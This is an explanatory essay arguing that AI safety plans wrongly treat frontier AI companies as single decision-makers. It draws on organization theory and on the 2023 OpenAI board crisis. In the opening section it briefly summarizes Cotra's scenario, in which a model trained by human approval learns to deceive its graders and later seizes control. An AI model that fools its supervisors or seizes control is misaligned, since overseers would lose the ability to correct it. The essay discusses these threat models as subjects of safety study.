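# Frontier AI companies as divided organizations, and the safety plans that treat them as one decision-maker

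## Safety plans that treat an AI company as a single decision-maker

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Over the past few years, people who worry that humans could lose control of such models have written plans for what these companies should test, whom they should warn, and when they should slow down or release a model as their models grow more powerful. Several of these writers simplify by treating the company as one agent that looks at the evidence, forms a view of the danger, picks a course of action and follows it.

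An organization treated as a single decision-maker is called a unitary actor. People talk about organizations this way in everyday speech ("Google wants", "France fears"), and it usually does no harm. The assumption matters more in a plan for handling a dangerous technology. Such a plan may require a company to hold back its most valuable product, and directors, executives, researchers, safety staff, investors and suppliers are likely to disagree about whether to do that.

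### Nearcasting and the Magma scenario

The fullest plan of this kind is in Holden Karnofsky's essay series *AI Strategy Nearcasting* (2022). Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, at the time and has since moved to Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

He was trying to resolve a deadlock over how to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might be decades away or very close, and an action that helps under one theory of how it arrives does harm under another. For example, giving a careful company a bigger lead looks good if what matters is who gets there first, but bad if what matters is that nobody feels they are in a race.

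Karnofsky's solution was the nearcast, which answers strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming it arrives in a world much like today's. The name plays on the election "nowcast", an estimate of who would win if the vote took place today, which is easier to produce than a forecast of the real result. A nearcast provides a starting point for asking how the future is likely to differ from the present. It also focuses attention on the case where transformative AI arrives soon, when people would have the least time to react. Repeating the exercise every few years shows how the advice changes. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly in at least some respects" in hindsight.

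He borrowed Magma, the imaginary company at the centre of his nearcast, from Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). Cotra's Magma trains a single powerful model, Alex, by rewarding it whenever people approve of how it handles a wide range of difficult tasks. She argues that Alex would learn to look safe to the people grading it and would try to seize control once many copies of it were at work in the world. She assumes that Magma races ahead and takes only basic precautions so that she can examine what would happen if nobody made a special effort. She does not claim that real companies will behave like that, and she calls the exact scenario very unlikely.

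Karnofsky uses the same hypothetical company, Magma, but his version takes the danger seriously. It has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within about a year, by roughly the method Cotra describes. Its limited lead lets it hold a system back for safety for somewhere between 6 and 24 months without fearing that a competitor will release a similar but less safe system in the meantime. The scenario otherwise assumes a world much like today's.

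Karnofsky splits the question of what Magma should do into two. One is the alignment question of how Magma can get its system to pursue what people would want it to pursue. This is difficult because training by approval rewards whatever looks good to the supervisor, and sometimes the best way to look good is to fool the supervisor. Karnofsky considers properties Magma might train for, such as honesty and a willingness to let humans correct the system or shut it down. The methods he discusses are more accurate grading, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release, and AI systems that check one another's work.

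The deployment question is when and how Magma should use the system, given that it cannot be sure the system is safe or how close its rivals are. Karnofsky argues that Magma may cause the catastrophe itself if it builds and releases the system ("action risk"), but that somebody less careful may cause it if Magma holds off ("inaction risk"). He proposes that until Magma has a system that is both powerful and trustworthy, it should work on alignment, tighten its security, share evidence about the risks and seek deals with competitors, even mergers. Once it has such a system, it should use it to protect the world against other people's unsafe ones, for instance by finding and patching security holes, and should keep improving it so that the careful side stays ahead. Throughout, Magma works with IAIA, an invented international agency that monitors AI projects and may push to shut down dangerous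 ones.

### How the plans describe the company

Karnofsky writes about Magma, his hypothetical AI company, as if it were a single person. Before the breakthrough, Magma "believes itself to be close to developing transformative AI systems". Its "top-level goal" is to lower the odds that less careful actors cause a catastrophe while avoiding causing one itself. When he imagines the company choosing to hold off, he has its leadership say, "We don't want to cause an existential catastrophe", and no one expresses a different view.

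He says he follows one leading company "purely for convenience" and would give much the same advice to several. He limits the cast to Magma and the agency to keep the scenario concrete, not because he expects only two actors to matter. He assumes that both are good actors who do what they can for humanity "in actuality, not just in intention", and that each sees the other that way. He calls this setup relatively rosy and warns that relations between the two could turn out worse.

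Most of these caveats concern Magma's surroundings, but the phrase "in actuality, not just in intention" assumes away the gap between what a company means to do and what it does. Karnofsky knew about that gap. In separate advice to AI companies, he pictured a leader who turns down a profitable release and then has to deal with "lots of angry employees and investors" asking about the value of their shares. He suggested preparing early by screening staff and investors for people likely to accept such a decision, telling them plainly that one may come, and adopting a legal structure that leaves the final call with people who are free to put humanity's interests ahead of profit. On a charitable reading of the nearcast, Magma has already done this work well enough that its leaders can speak for everyone. How close any real company has come to that is an empirical question, and the nearcast assumes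 a favourable answer.

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) used the same device three years later, and is shorter and more blunt. Clymer's Magma is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025 and "has the sole objective of minimizing risks" on the scale of a world takeover by AI systems or by humans who control them. Magma believes that vastly superhuman AI could follow within a year of AI automating its own software research, and it is unsure how hard safety will be. It can adjust three "knobs": how fast to advance its models, how much to prepare for future risks rather than address present ones, and how to divide its safety effort among different kinds of work.

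Clymer recommends that Magma advance its models nearly as fast as it can until AI systems speed up AI software research about threefold, giving up no more than about 5% of its speed for safety. Its safety budget should go mostly into preparation, especially raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extreme security. He reasons that the early models are probably too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe and that a slowdown by one company probably won't slow the others, so moving fast adds little risk and brings money, influence and better tools. Later, the case for speed weakens. Clymer then sees three possible outcomes for Magma: it hands its research over to trustworthy AI systems, it joins a long pause that the leading developers have agreed on, or it slows down alone and lets its rivals overtake it, which he calls "self-destruction".

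Clymer offers all this as a rough playbook that no company could follow exactly. A company that self-destructs gives up its place at the front, and much of its future income, to free resources for safety and send the world a costly signal. This is a hard but coherent choice for an agent with a single objective, but in a company with shareholders, and with staff who hold shares, somebody has to persuade the others to go along with it. Clymer's plan mentions investors in a list of strategies, where Magma releases models partly to attract their money, but it treats them as a resource and gives them no vote.

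The name Magma now covers three different companies. Cotra's is reckless, Karnofsky's is careful, and Clymer's hurries at first out of caution. Each author sets the company's character at the start and works out what follows. This is a reasonable thought experiment, and it usefully separates what a company ought to do from whether anyone there could get it done, but it assumes an answer to the second question.

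### What the unitary-actor assumption contains

Treating a company as a unitary actor assumes that it has one set of aims, that the part that decides knows whatever any other part knows, and that the company does what that part decides. In decision theory terms, the company has one ranking of outcomes and one set of probabilities, and the action it takes is the action it chose. Talk of Magma's "sole objective" assumes a single set of aims, "Magma believes" assumes shared information, and the knob metaphor assumes faithful execution, since turning a knob moves the machine.

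A company can fail any one of these while meeting the other two. Suppose Magma's testers find that a new model deceives them, and the question is whether to hold it back for six months.

The first way a company can be divided is in its aims, even if everyone has read the test report and will carry out whatever the company decides. The investors are thinking about half a year of lost sales, while the safety staff are thinking about a disaster. The company has no single way of weighing the two, so its decision depends on who has the last word. That decision may flip when one director retires, even though the model hasn't changed.

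A company can also fail when everyone in it has the same aims but not the same information. Suppose they would all want to delay a release if they knew what an internal report had found. The report is still with the team that wrote it, in a draft that hedges its main finding, so the chief executive approves the release in good faith.

Execution can still fail when everyone knows about the deception and wants the delay. Suppose the board orders the delay by forbidding "release". A product group with a deadline might decide that a trial with forty customers doesn't count as a release.

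The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. Better reporting would have prevented the mistake with the draft, but it would do nothing to resolve the quarrel between investors and safety staff. It might even worsen the quarrel, because each side would know more precisely what it stood to lose.

Growth strains all three. In an online discussion of AI companies, an OpenAI employee wrote that the company had roughly doubled in size every year since the employee joined, and that a shared culture takes constant effort to maintain above about ten people. The employee said that recruits from other technology firms cluster together and bring their old habits, forming "entire little googletowns and amazontowns". The employee added that most people there have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading, and care about the pay, the work, their colleagues and their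 families. This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, it would be hard to say what OpenAI as a whole believes.

Kovarik's essay *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* argues that a company can do something reckless even if everyone in it would prefer that it didn't. He imagines a company that can either deploy a system that might destroy the world or go slowly and lose revenue. From a purely financial point of view, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad, because the company is worth nothing after either. A company that followed only its financial interest might therefore accept some risk of destroying the world to avoid bankruptcy.

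One would expect the employees to object, but Kovarik lists ordinary ways in which their objections could have no effect. The company can hire people who are reluctant to speak up. It can keep those who know most about the danger in an isolated team. Anyone who refuses an order alone may lose their job to a slightly less skilled replacement. This delays the company but harms the objector much more, so each person complies while wishing that everyone would refuse. Such habits can spread without a plot, simply because they help companies survive. From outside, the firm would look like a unitary actor pursuing profit very consistently, and a planner who inferred its members' wishes from its conduct would get them wrong.

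Kovarik presents these mechanisms as a proof of possibility and says they are not an accurate picture of what drives real AI companies. One reader replied that many employees sincerely believe their own company would use its power better than whichever rival replaced it, so they accept the risky course because they think it is safer overall. This explanation is at least as plausible as Kovarik's. The reader found it worrying that so many people at so many different companies believe this. If this explanation is right, a company's aims are more unified than Kovarik's story suggests, and the problem is what its employees believe.

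### Who can grant or withhold what

Seven groups recur in disputes over what a frontier AI company should do. Each controls something the others need.

| Party | What it can grant or withhold |
|---|---|
| Directors | The chief executive's job, and approval for the largest decisions |
| Chief executive | Budgets, appointments, and the order to train or release a model |
| Research leaders | The design of the next model, and the know-how to train it |
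| Safety staff | Test results, and a verdict on a model that outsiders will trust |
| Other staff | The daily work, and the choice to stay or leave, alone or together |
| Investors | New money, and votes on who sits on the board where their shares carry them |
| Cloud suppliers | The computing power that training and products run on, and the terms of payment |

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders choose the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. Several frontier AI companies have deliberately changed this arrangement. But the legal right to decide is only one item in the table, and a party without that right can sometimes make a decision impossible to carry out.

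*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that real power at AI companies lies less with the celebrity chief executives than with the people who build the models, because those people are so hard to replace. An accomplished technologist had told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more. Staff at AI companies had already pushed back against military contracts, asked a regulator to investigate their own employer, and threatened a mass resignation until a dismissed chief executive returned.

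The same commentary describes the limits of that power. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and the leaders control the budgets. Perhaps no single employee could stop a release. When people resign because they cannot change the company's direction, the company replaces them, often with people of similar views. This fits the table. Skilled staff can withhold a great deal if they act together but little individually. They may not act together for the sake of safety, since a threat to leave can be used to protect a careful policy or to force out the people who tried to impose one.

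Some of Karnofsky and Clymer's recommendations do not depend on whether the company acts as one agent. If training by approval teaches a model to fool its supervisors, it does so regardless of who sits on the board. Other recommendations depend heavily on the company acting as one agent, and might change if it is divided. For example, a delay of 6 to 24 months needs someone who can order it and keep it in place when colleagues may have the money, computing power or skills to undo it.

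## How divided organizations reach decisions

Political scientists recognized the problem with treating a government as a single decision-maker long before anyone wrote safety plans for AI companies. In October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and President Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Most commentators asked what each country had wanted, as though a country were a person with a plan. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) that this approach missed much of what had happened. He explained the blockade in three ways, each based on a different idea of who was acting. He later expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), which was widely used to teach students how governments decide.

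### Three explanations of one blockade

The rational-actor model treats a country as a single decision-maker. Kennedy's advisers considered six options: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike on the missile sites, and a blockade. On this account, Kennedy chose the blockade because it was firmer than a protest and less likely than bombing to start a war. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and would take place in waters that the US Navy dominated. Anyone who explains an event this way reasons backwards from the action to a goal it served. An ingenious analyst can find such a goal for almost any action, so the explanation is hard to refute.

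In the organizational-process model, a government is a loose collection of large organizations, each with its own routines. Leaders can choose only among things these organizations already know how to do, and they depend on the same routines for information. For example, an American agent in Cuba saw the tail end of a missile on September 12. Agents' reports usually took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and this one arrived on September 21, two days after the intelligence chiefs had met and concluded that the Soviets wouldn't put offensive missiles on the island. On October 4 a committee approved a flight over western Cuba. The successful flight came ten days later, after the State Department had pressed for a less risky option and the Air Force and the CIA had fought over whose pilots should fly it.

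Routines also shaped the options. Kennedy at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missile sites alone. Air Force planners, who already had plans for dealing with Castro, proposed a bombing campaign of up to 500 sorties and advised that nothing smaller could guarantee success. They had listed the missiles as mobile, so a small strike might miss some. Allison wrote that the missiles were "mobile in the sense that small houses are mobile". Civilian experts found that moving one took six days, but this was in the second week of the crisis, after Kennedy had announced the blockade.

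In the governmental-politics model, which Allison first called bureaucratic politics, decisions come from bargaining among leaders who hold different jobs and see different problems. The result may be one that none of them intended. The military chiefs saw a chance to get rid of Castro. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, saw a risk of nuclear war over missiles that barely changed the military balance. Kennedy had publicly promised not to tolerate such missiles, and congressional elections were weeks away. The blockade became hard to resist once McNamara, the president's brother Robert and his aide Theodore Sorensen all supported it, because these were the advisers Kennedy trusted most. Allison thought that if the crisis had come eighteen months earlier, Robert Kennedy and Sorensen would not have been in the inner group and the United States would most probably have bombed Cuba.

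### What the critics found wrong

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) argues that Allison's version of the rational actor is too simple. It mostly pursues one goal, faces no uncertainty and doesn't think through how an opponent will respond. Once the model includes multiple goals, uncertainty and strategic thinking, even a perfectly unified actor can do puzzling things. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rational players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In some inspection games, the only stable strategy is to be unpredictable.

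An AI company that deplores a race while taking part in it may be badly divided, but it may also be acting as a single decision-maker that doesn't trust its rivals. An outcome that everyone at the company regrets is therefore weak evidence of division.

They also thought that the organizational-process model underrated routines. Simple rules can produce complex behavior, as in chess, which has six kinds of piece and a handful of rules but more possible games than anyone could ever play. An organization can also be more reliable than any of its parts. When the US Navy was developing the Polaris missile, it had several teams work separately on the same key component. If each of *n* teams succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four teams that each have a 50% chance, that comes to 94%. Routines also made the blockade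 possible, since nobody could have invented one from scratch in a week.

Bendor and Hammond's most damaging question about the politics is why a president would bargain with people he appointed and can dismiss. They found two reasons in the older literature. A subordinate may have outside allies, such as members of Congress, who can cause trouble for the president, or may know something the president doesn't. Otherwise, the boss can simply decide. The chief executive of an AI company may face both difficulties, since a head of research can have offers from rivals, and the safety staff may know more about the tests because they ran them. Directors can face them too, as OpenAI's did when they dismissed their chief executive in November 2023.

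The critics also asked whether Kennedy's advisers disagreed about goals at all. Perhaps they all wanted the missiles gone without a war and differed about what would work. People with the same goal but different beliefs have a reason to try persuading one another before trading favours. The critics seem largely right about the missile crisis. In Allison's own telling, Kennedy gave up his first choice after people he trusted argued against it and the Air Force gave him a bad estimate. He seems to have been acting on advice, some of it wrong, more than conceding in a negotiation.

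Allison's slogan for the governmental-politics model, "where you stand depends on where you sit", also fits the crisis unevenly. The defense secretary oversaw the armed forces but started out as one of the least warlike participants. Bendor and Hammond added that the model includes so many factors, down to the players' personalities, that it is hard to say what would count against it. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein judged that the book's 1999 revised edition still neither explained the crisis nor fixed some of the conceptual problems.

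These criticisms mean that anyone who blames an outcome on internal politics needs stronger evidence. They do not justify treating a government as a person, because what "the United States" wanted cannot explain the late report or the bad estimate.

### The firm as a coalition

Allison borrowed much of his organizational model from a study of businesses, Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Cyert and March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, whereas economists usually assumed that a firm maximizes profit. The coalition's members want different things and stay because each gets enough, in a mix of money and promises about policy. An AI company might promise a safety researcher a share of its computing power and an investor fast growth without anyone checking whether it can keep both promises.

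Cyert and March thought that such firms mostly hold together without settling their priorities. Each department works on its own piece of the problem and aims for results that are good enough. The firm attends to its goals one after another, so it may hire safety researchers in the spring after an embarrassing incident and move everyone onto a product launch in the autumn. The two goals conflict only when pursuing both requires the same people or chips at the same time.

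Money helps reduce conflict inside a firm. In good years a firm gives its members more than it must to keep them, and Cyert and March called this surplus "slack". When slack shrinks, members renegotiate bargains they had stopped thinking about. A safety team's budget during a boom is therefore a poor guide to how much the rest of the coalition values the team.

Conflict of this kind can sometimes help a company adapt. When a change in the outside world strengthens one group at the expense of another, the company may change course sooner than if it had waited for everyone to agree. For example, a serious accident might give the safety staff more influence than they would gain from years of writing memos.

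### Delegated work and hidden knowledge

Coalition members bargain as rough equals, but much of the work in a company is done on instruction. Economists call the person who gives a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent does or knows. *Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, divides the cost of this problem into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees, and the loss that remains despite both.

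A company can sincerely order a safety test while giving its managers a financial reason to skip it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager gets a $100,000 bonus if a model ships this quarter. If the team runs a slow safety test, it has a 60% chance of making the date. Quietly skipping the test raises that to 90%, which is worth $30,000 to the manager on average. If the company catches one skipped test in ten and fines the manager $200,000, skipping costs the manager $20,000 on average, so a manager who cares only about money will skip. To prevent this, the company would have to catch more than 15% of skipped tests, or change the bonus or the fine. Real managers also care about things other than money.

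Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed that the problem gets worse when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, because strong rewards for the measurable tasks pull effort away from the rest. It is easy to measure whether a team met a launch date, but hard to measure how thoroughly it searched for dangerous behaviour, because if the model is safe, careless and careful searches both find nothing.

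### Leaving and complaining

A member who dislikes where an organization is heading can leave or complain. Albert Hirschman named these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He had been puzzled by Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to lorries. The government covered the lost revenue, so neither lost customers nor complaints put much pressure on the managers to improve.

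Exit can therefore weaken voice by removing the people most likely to use it. It can also strengthen voice, because a complaint is taken more seriously when the person making it could plausibly leave. Hirschman thought that loyalty often favors voice, because a loyal member stays longer than self-interest would suggest and spends the time trying to change things, while still being able to threaten to leave.

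He saw a further difficulty when what an organization produces affects everyone, including people who leave. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, whereas a customer who gives up on a bad railway no longer has to ride it. The official may stay to prevent something worse, and this reason seems stronger as things get worse. A researcher who believes their AI company is endangering the world is in the same position, because resigning doesn't protect them from the company's models. The argument for staying may be correct, but people who just want to keep a good job can also make it, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason someone has for staying.

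### When the order of votes picks the result

Even if everyone stays, tells the truth and carries out decisions faithfully, a group may have no consistent preference. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Suppose three equal factions on a company's board must choose between a pause (P), a limited release to selected customers (L) and a full release (F).

The cautious faction ranks keeping the model secret (P) first, a limited release (L) second, and selling to everybody (F) third. The commercial faction wants revenue without a scandal and ranks the options L, F, P. The third faction thinks a limited release earns little and gives rivals a look at the model, so it puts L last and ranks the options F, P, L.

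Two of the three factions prefer a pause to a limited release, two prefer a limited release to a full one, and two prefer a full release to a pause. Each option therefore loses to another in a majority vote, even though every faction ranks the three consistently. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can get any result by choosing which two go first.

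| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L against F | L | L against P | Pause |
| P against F | F | F against L | Limited release |
| P against L | P | P against F | Full release |

The chair can get the option they favour by putting it last. Directors who see this coming can vote tactically, but the chair can still control the result. For example, when a pause comes last, the commercial faction, which likes a pause least, can see that a limited release would lose to it. The faction therefore votes for the full release in the first round, and the full release goes on to win. A chair who expects tactical voting can use a different order to get the same option, because each of the three orders still leads to a different result.

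If each faction picked one of the six possible rankings at random, a circle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. Real preferences aren't random, and many disputes have a natural middle option. If the last faction ranked the options F, L, P, a limited release would beat both alternatives and the order wouldn't matter. A circle requires a faction that ranks the compromise last, which is plausible when the question is whether to reveal a powerful model to competitors.

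Few companies settle such things by formal votes among factions, but an organization chart can have some of the same effects. Bendor and Hammond point out that a hierarchy determines which options people compare with each other, and at what level. If the product and safety teams first choose between a limited and a full release, and the chief executive then weighs their choice against a pause, somebody has in effect set the order of votes, perhaps without noticing.

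### Why division protects the default

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis counted the people and bodies whose agreement a country needs to change a policy. He called them veto players, and argued that change generally gets harder as their number grows and as their views move further apart.

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model and will pause only if six parties agree: the board, the chief executive, the head of research, the head of product, the largest investor and the main cloud supplier. If each approves with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the pause goes through with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so it fails almost half the time even though every party is very likely to support it.

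Under the reverse rule, the company releases nothing if any of the six objects. If each party has a 0.1 probability of objecting, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. This is the Polaris formula, with objections in place of successful teams. The parties are as agreeable as before, but dividing the decision among them now makes release less likely.

Division within a company favors whatever happens by default, whether that is caution or speed. Requiring a safety committee's approval for a release makes a release less likely, but requiring it for a pause makes a pause less likely too, however much the committee's members care about safety. The default can also change at launch. Before launch, a company with a formal approval body needs agreement to release a model. Afterward, customers depend on the model and it stays available unless people agree to withdraw it, so an objection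 that would have stopped the release may not be enough to force a withdrawal.

The calculations assume that the six parties decide independently, but they surely don't, because they read the same test results and talk to one another. If they always decided alike, they would act as one party, so the pause would pass 90% of the time and objections would stop the release only 10% of the time. If they decided alike half the time and independently the other half, the figures would be 72% and 28%. At the other extreme, if no two parties ever refused on the same occasion, the pause would pass only 40% of the time, because six separate 10% chances of refusal add up to 60%. Tsebelis made the related point that a veto player whose policy positions lie within the range of the others' adds no further obstacle, so six executives who think alike may amount to a single veto.

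A dominant chief executive has a similar effect. If the chief executive can overrule or replace the other five, only the chief executive's probability matters, and the figures return to 90% and 10%. Even a chief executive who approves pauses 30% of the time would deliver more of them alone than with five other people holding vetoes, which would cut the figure to 18%. The same power makes it easier to push through a release. Concentrating authority makes a company more like the single decision-maker in the safety plans, but that helps only if the person in charge is about as careful as the plans assume.

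### What one would expect to see inside an AI company

Suppose again that a company's testers find that a new model deceives them, and that somebody now proposes a six-month delay. Nearly all of these theories allow for the company to release the model on schedule anyway, so the release alone would be weak evidence for any one of them, but they differ in what else they predict.

If the company is close to a rational actor, worse test results or a bigger lead over rivals should produce longer delays, and replacing the head of product should make little difference. If internal politics decides, the same evidence should produce different decisions depending on who takes part, and reversals should follow changes of personnel. Allison made a similar forecast about the Vietnam War, predicting that North Vietnam would surrender when new people took power in Hanoi rather than when the existing leaders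 changed their minds. North Vietnam never surrendered, so the forecast went untested, but it is still useful to compare how new evidence and new people affect a company's decisions.

If routines shaped decisions, the evidence would look different. A finding of deception might have no effect because the release checklist has no item for it. Staff might respond to an unfamiliar request, such as a six-month delay, with something they already know how to do, such as another round of the usual tests. The company would tend to add new procedures only after failures.

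If a frontier AI company is a coalition of the kind Cyert and March described, it would make promises that can't all be kept, and quarrels over computing power would get worse when money is tight. If it has a principal-agent problem, warnings would grow milder on their way to the board, and launch dates would hold while less measurable work slips. One could check whether warnings grow milder by comparing what the testers wrote with what the directors read.

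Hirschman's theory concerns what happens over several years. It suggests that employees will complain before they resign, and that the company will pay more attention to complaints from people it would struggle to replace. After many employees leave, the company might become calmer, and an outsider could easily mistake the calm for agreement.

Where votes and vetoes matter most, people would spend a surprising amount of effort arguing about procedure, such as which proposal comes first, what counts as a release, and whether the model ships if the meeting ends without a decision.

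## The board's power and its limits at OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. The directors had formal control, the legal right to decide, but lacked effective control, the ability to make a decision hold when others resist it.

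The most detailed evidence about those five days comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. Musk, who co-founded the company and left its board in 2018, accused them of abandoning their charitable purpose. His lawyers questioned most of the main participants under oath, some in depositions (recorded interviews before the trial) and some in court in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

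The trial did not settle who was right about the dismissal. A nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The testimony needs careful reading because lawyers chose their questions to help their clients, the witnesses were recalling events from two or more years earlier, and several of them had a lot of money at stake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, owned shares worth about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He still criticized both Altman and the board on which he had served, so his account doesn't clearly serve anyone's interests.

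### How four directors became a majority

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge of both. In 2018 OpenAI warned prospective investors in a term sheet that the directors' duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit" and that investors might think of their money as a donation. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists the term sheet among the trial exhibits. Microsoft later invested $13 billion without getting a board seat. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him, and that this was important.

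Sutskever said in his October 2025 deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote. He wouldn't call this planning, because for most of that time he didn't think removal was feasible. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members, but three left within months for separate reasons. That left Altman; his co-founder Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; Sutskever; and three independent directors. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority now took four votes instead of five.

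This fits Allison's idea that the same evidence can lead to different decisions depending on who takes part. The evidence against Altman also grew during 2023, so the departures can't fully explain the decision. But Sutskever had wanted Altman gone before much of that evidence reached the independent directors.

The directors had been fighting over board appointments well before the crisis. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that they had considered several AI safety experts for the empty seats, including Ajeya Cotra, who invented Magma. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a commercial background instead and contributed to a deadlock. In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave the board because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought the conflict didn't meet the standard the board had agreed on, and that Altman and Brockman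 wanted D'Angelo out because he had become a more active overseer.

Toner's seat came into question that October, when she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and he told Altman at one point that he supported removing her. A few weeks later he and Toner, neither of whom belonged to a fixed faction, voted together to dismiss Altman.

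### The 52-page memo

According to Toner, the move against Altman started when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. He then spoke with the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

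Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had already written a list of complaints, apparently for Altman himself, about "constant panic" and priorities that kept changing (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Reuters reported that Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

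Sutskever was afraid of leaks, so he sent the memo as a disappearing email and only to the three independent directors. He left Altman out because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

This secrecy made the claims hard to check. Sutskever had written, for example, that Altman had misreported the legal department's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed a safety review. He had heard this from Murati, hadn't asked the lawyer concerned, and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He also wrote that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive. Sutskever never asked that executive about it, and said that doing so "didn't occur to me". He suggested in the memo that the directors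 speak to several colleagues, but he didn't know whether they had.

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but it learns most of what it knows about the company from that person. OpenAI's directors thought Altman was an unreliable source and that asking around would alert him, so they relied on two of his subordinates, who had grievances. The accusations may still have been true, and Murati stood by her criticisms under oath. But the directors entered a public fight with evidence that was partly second-hand and that they could not easily show to anyone.

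### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company within hours.

The plan depended on Murati. She could have told her colleagues that she had shared the directors' concerns and supplied much of their evidence. Toner testified that Murati told them neither and was "remarkably passive". Murati had told the directors that she would serve only if they could "legitimize" the decision, but Toner thought Murati's own support would have legitimized it. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which way things would go and didn't realize that the outcome depended on her.

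Murati remembered events differently from Toner. She thought that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026). She said her complaints about Altman were entirely about management. She may have wanted him to change without wanting the board to remove him overnight, in which case her conduct was more consistent than Toner's account suggests. Still, her colleagues were deciding whether to trust the board without knowing that its evidence had come largely from her.

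Meanwhile, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about an "evil coup", according to McCauley's testimony in The Mendocino Voice (2026). At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that this was not such a case.

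Toner's answer was a defensible reading of the directors' duties, because the charity's purpose was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, whether or not the company survived. But it was a poor way to persuade people whose jobs and savings depended on OpenAI's survival.

On Saturday, or possibly Sunday, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever didn't know which side had approached the other first. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. They were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

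The board badly lacked a team that knew how to run a frontier AI company and didn't owe its position to Altman, and the merger would have provided one. But it might also have driven away the employees the directors needed to keep, some of whom had stayed when the Amodeis left.

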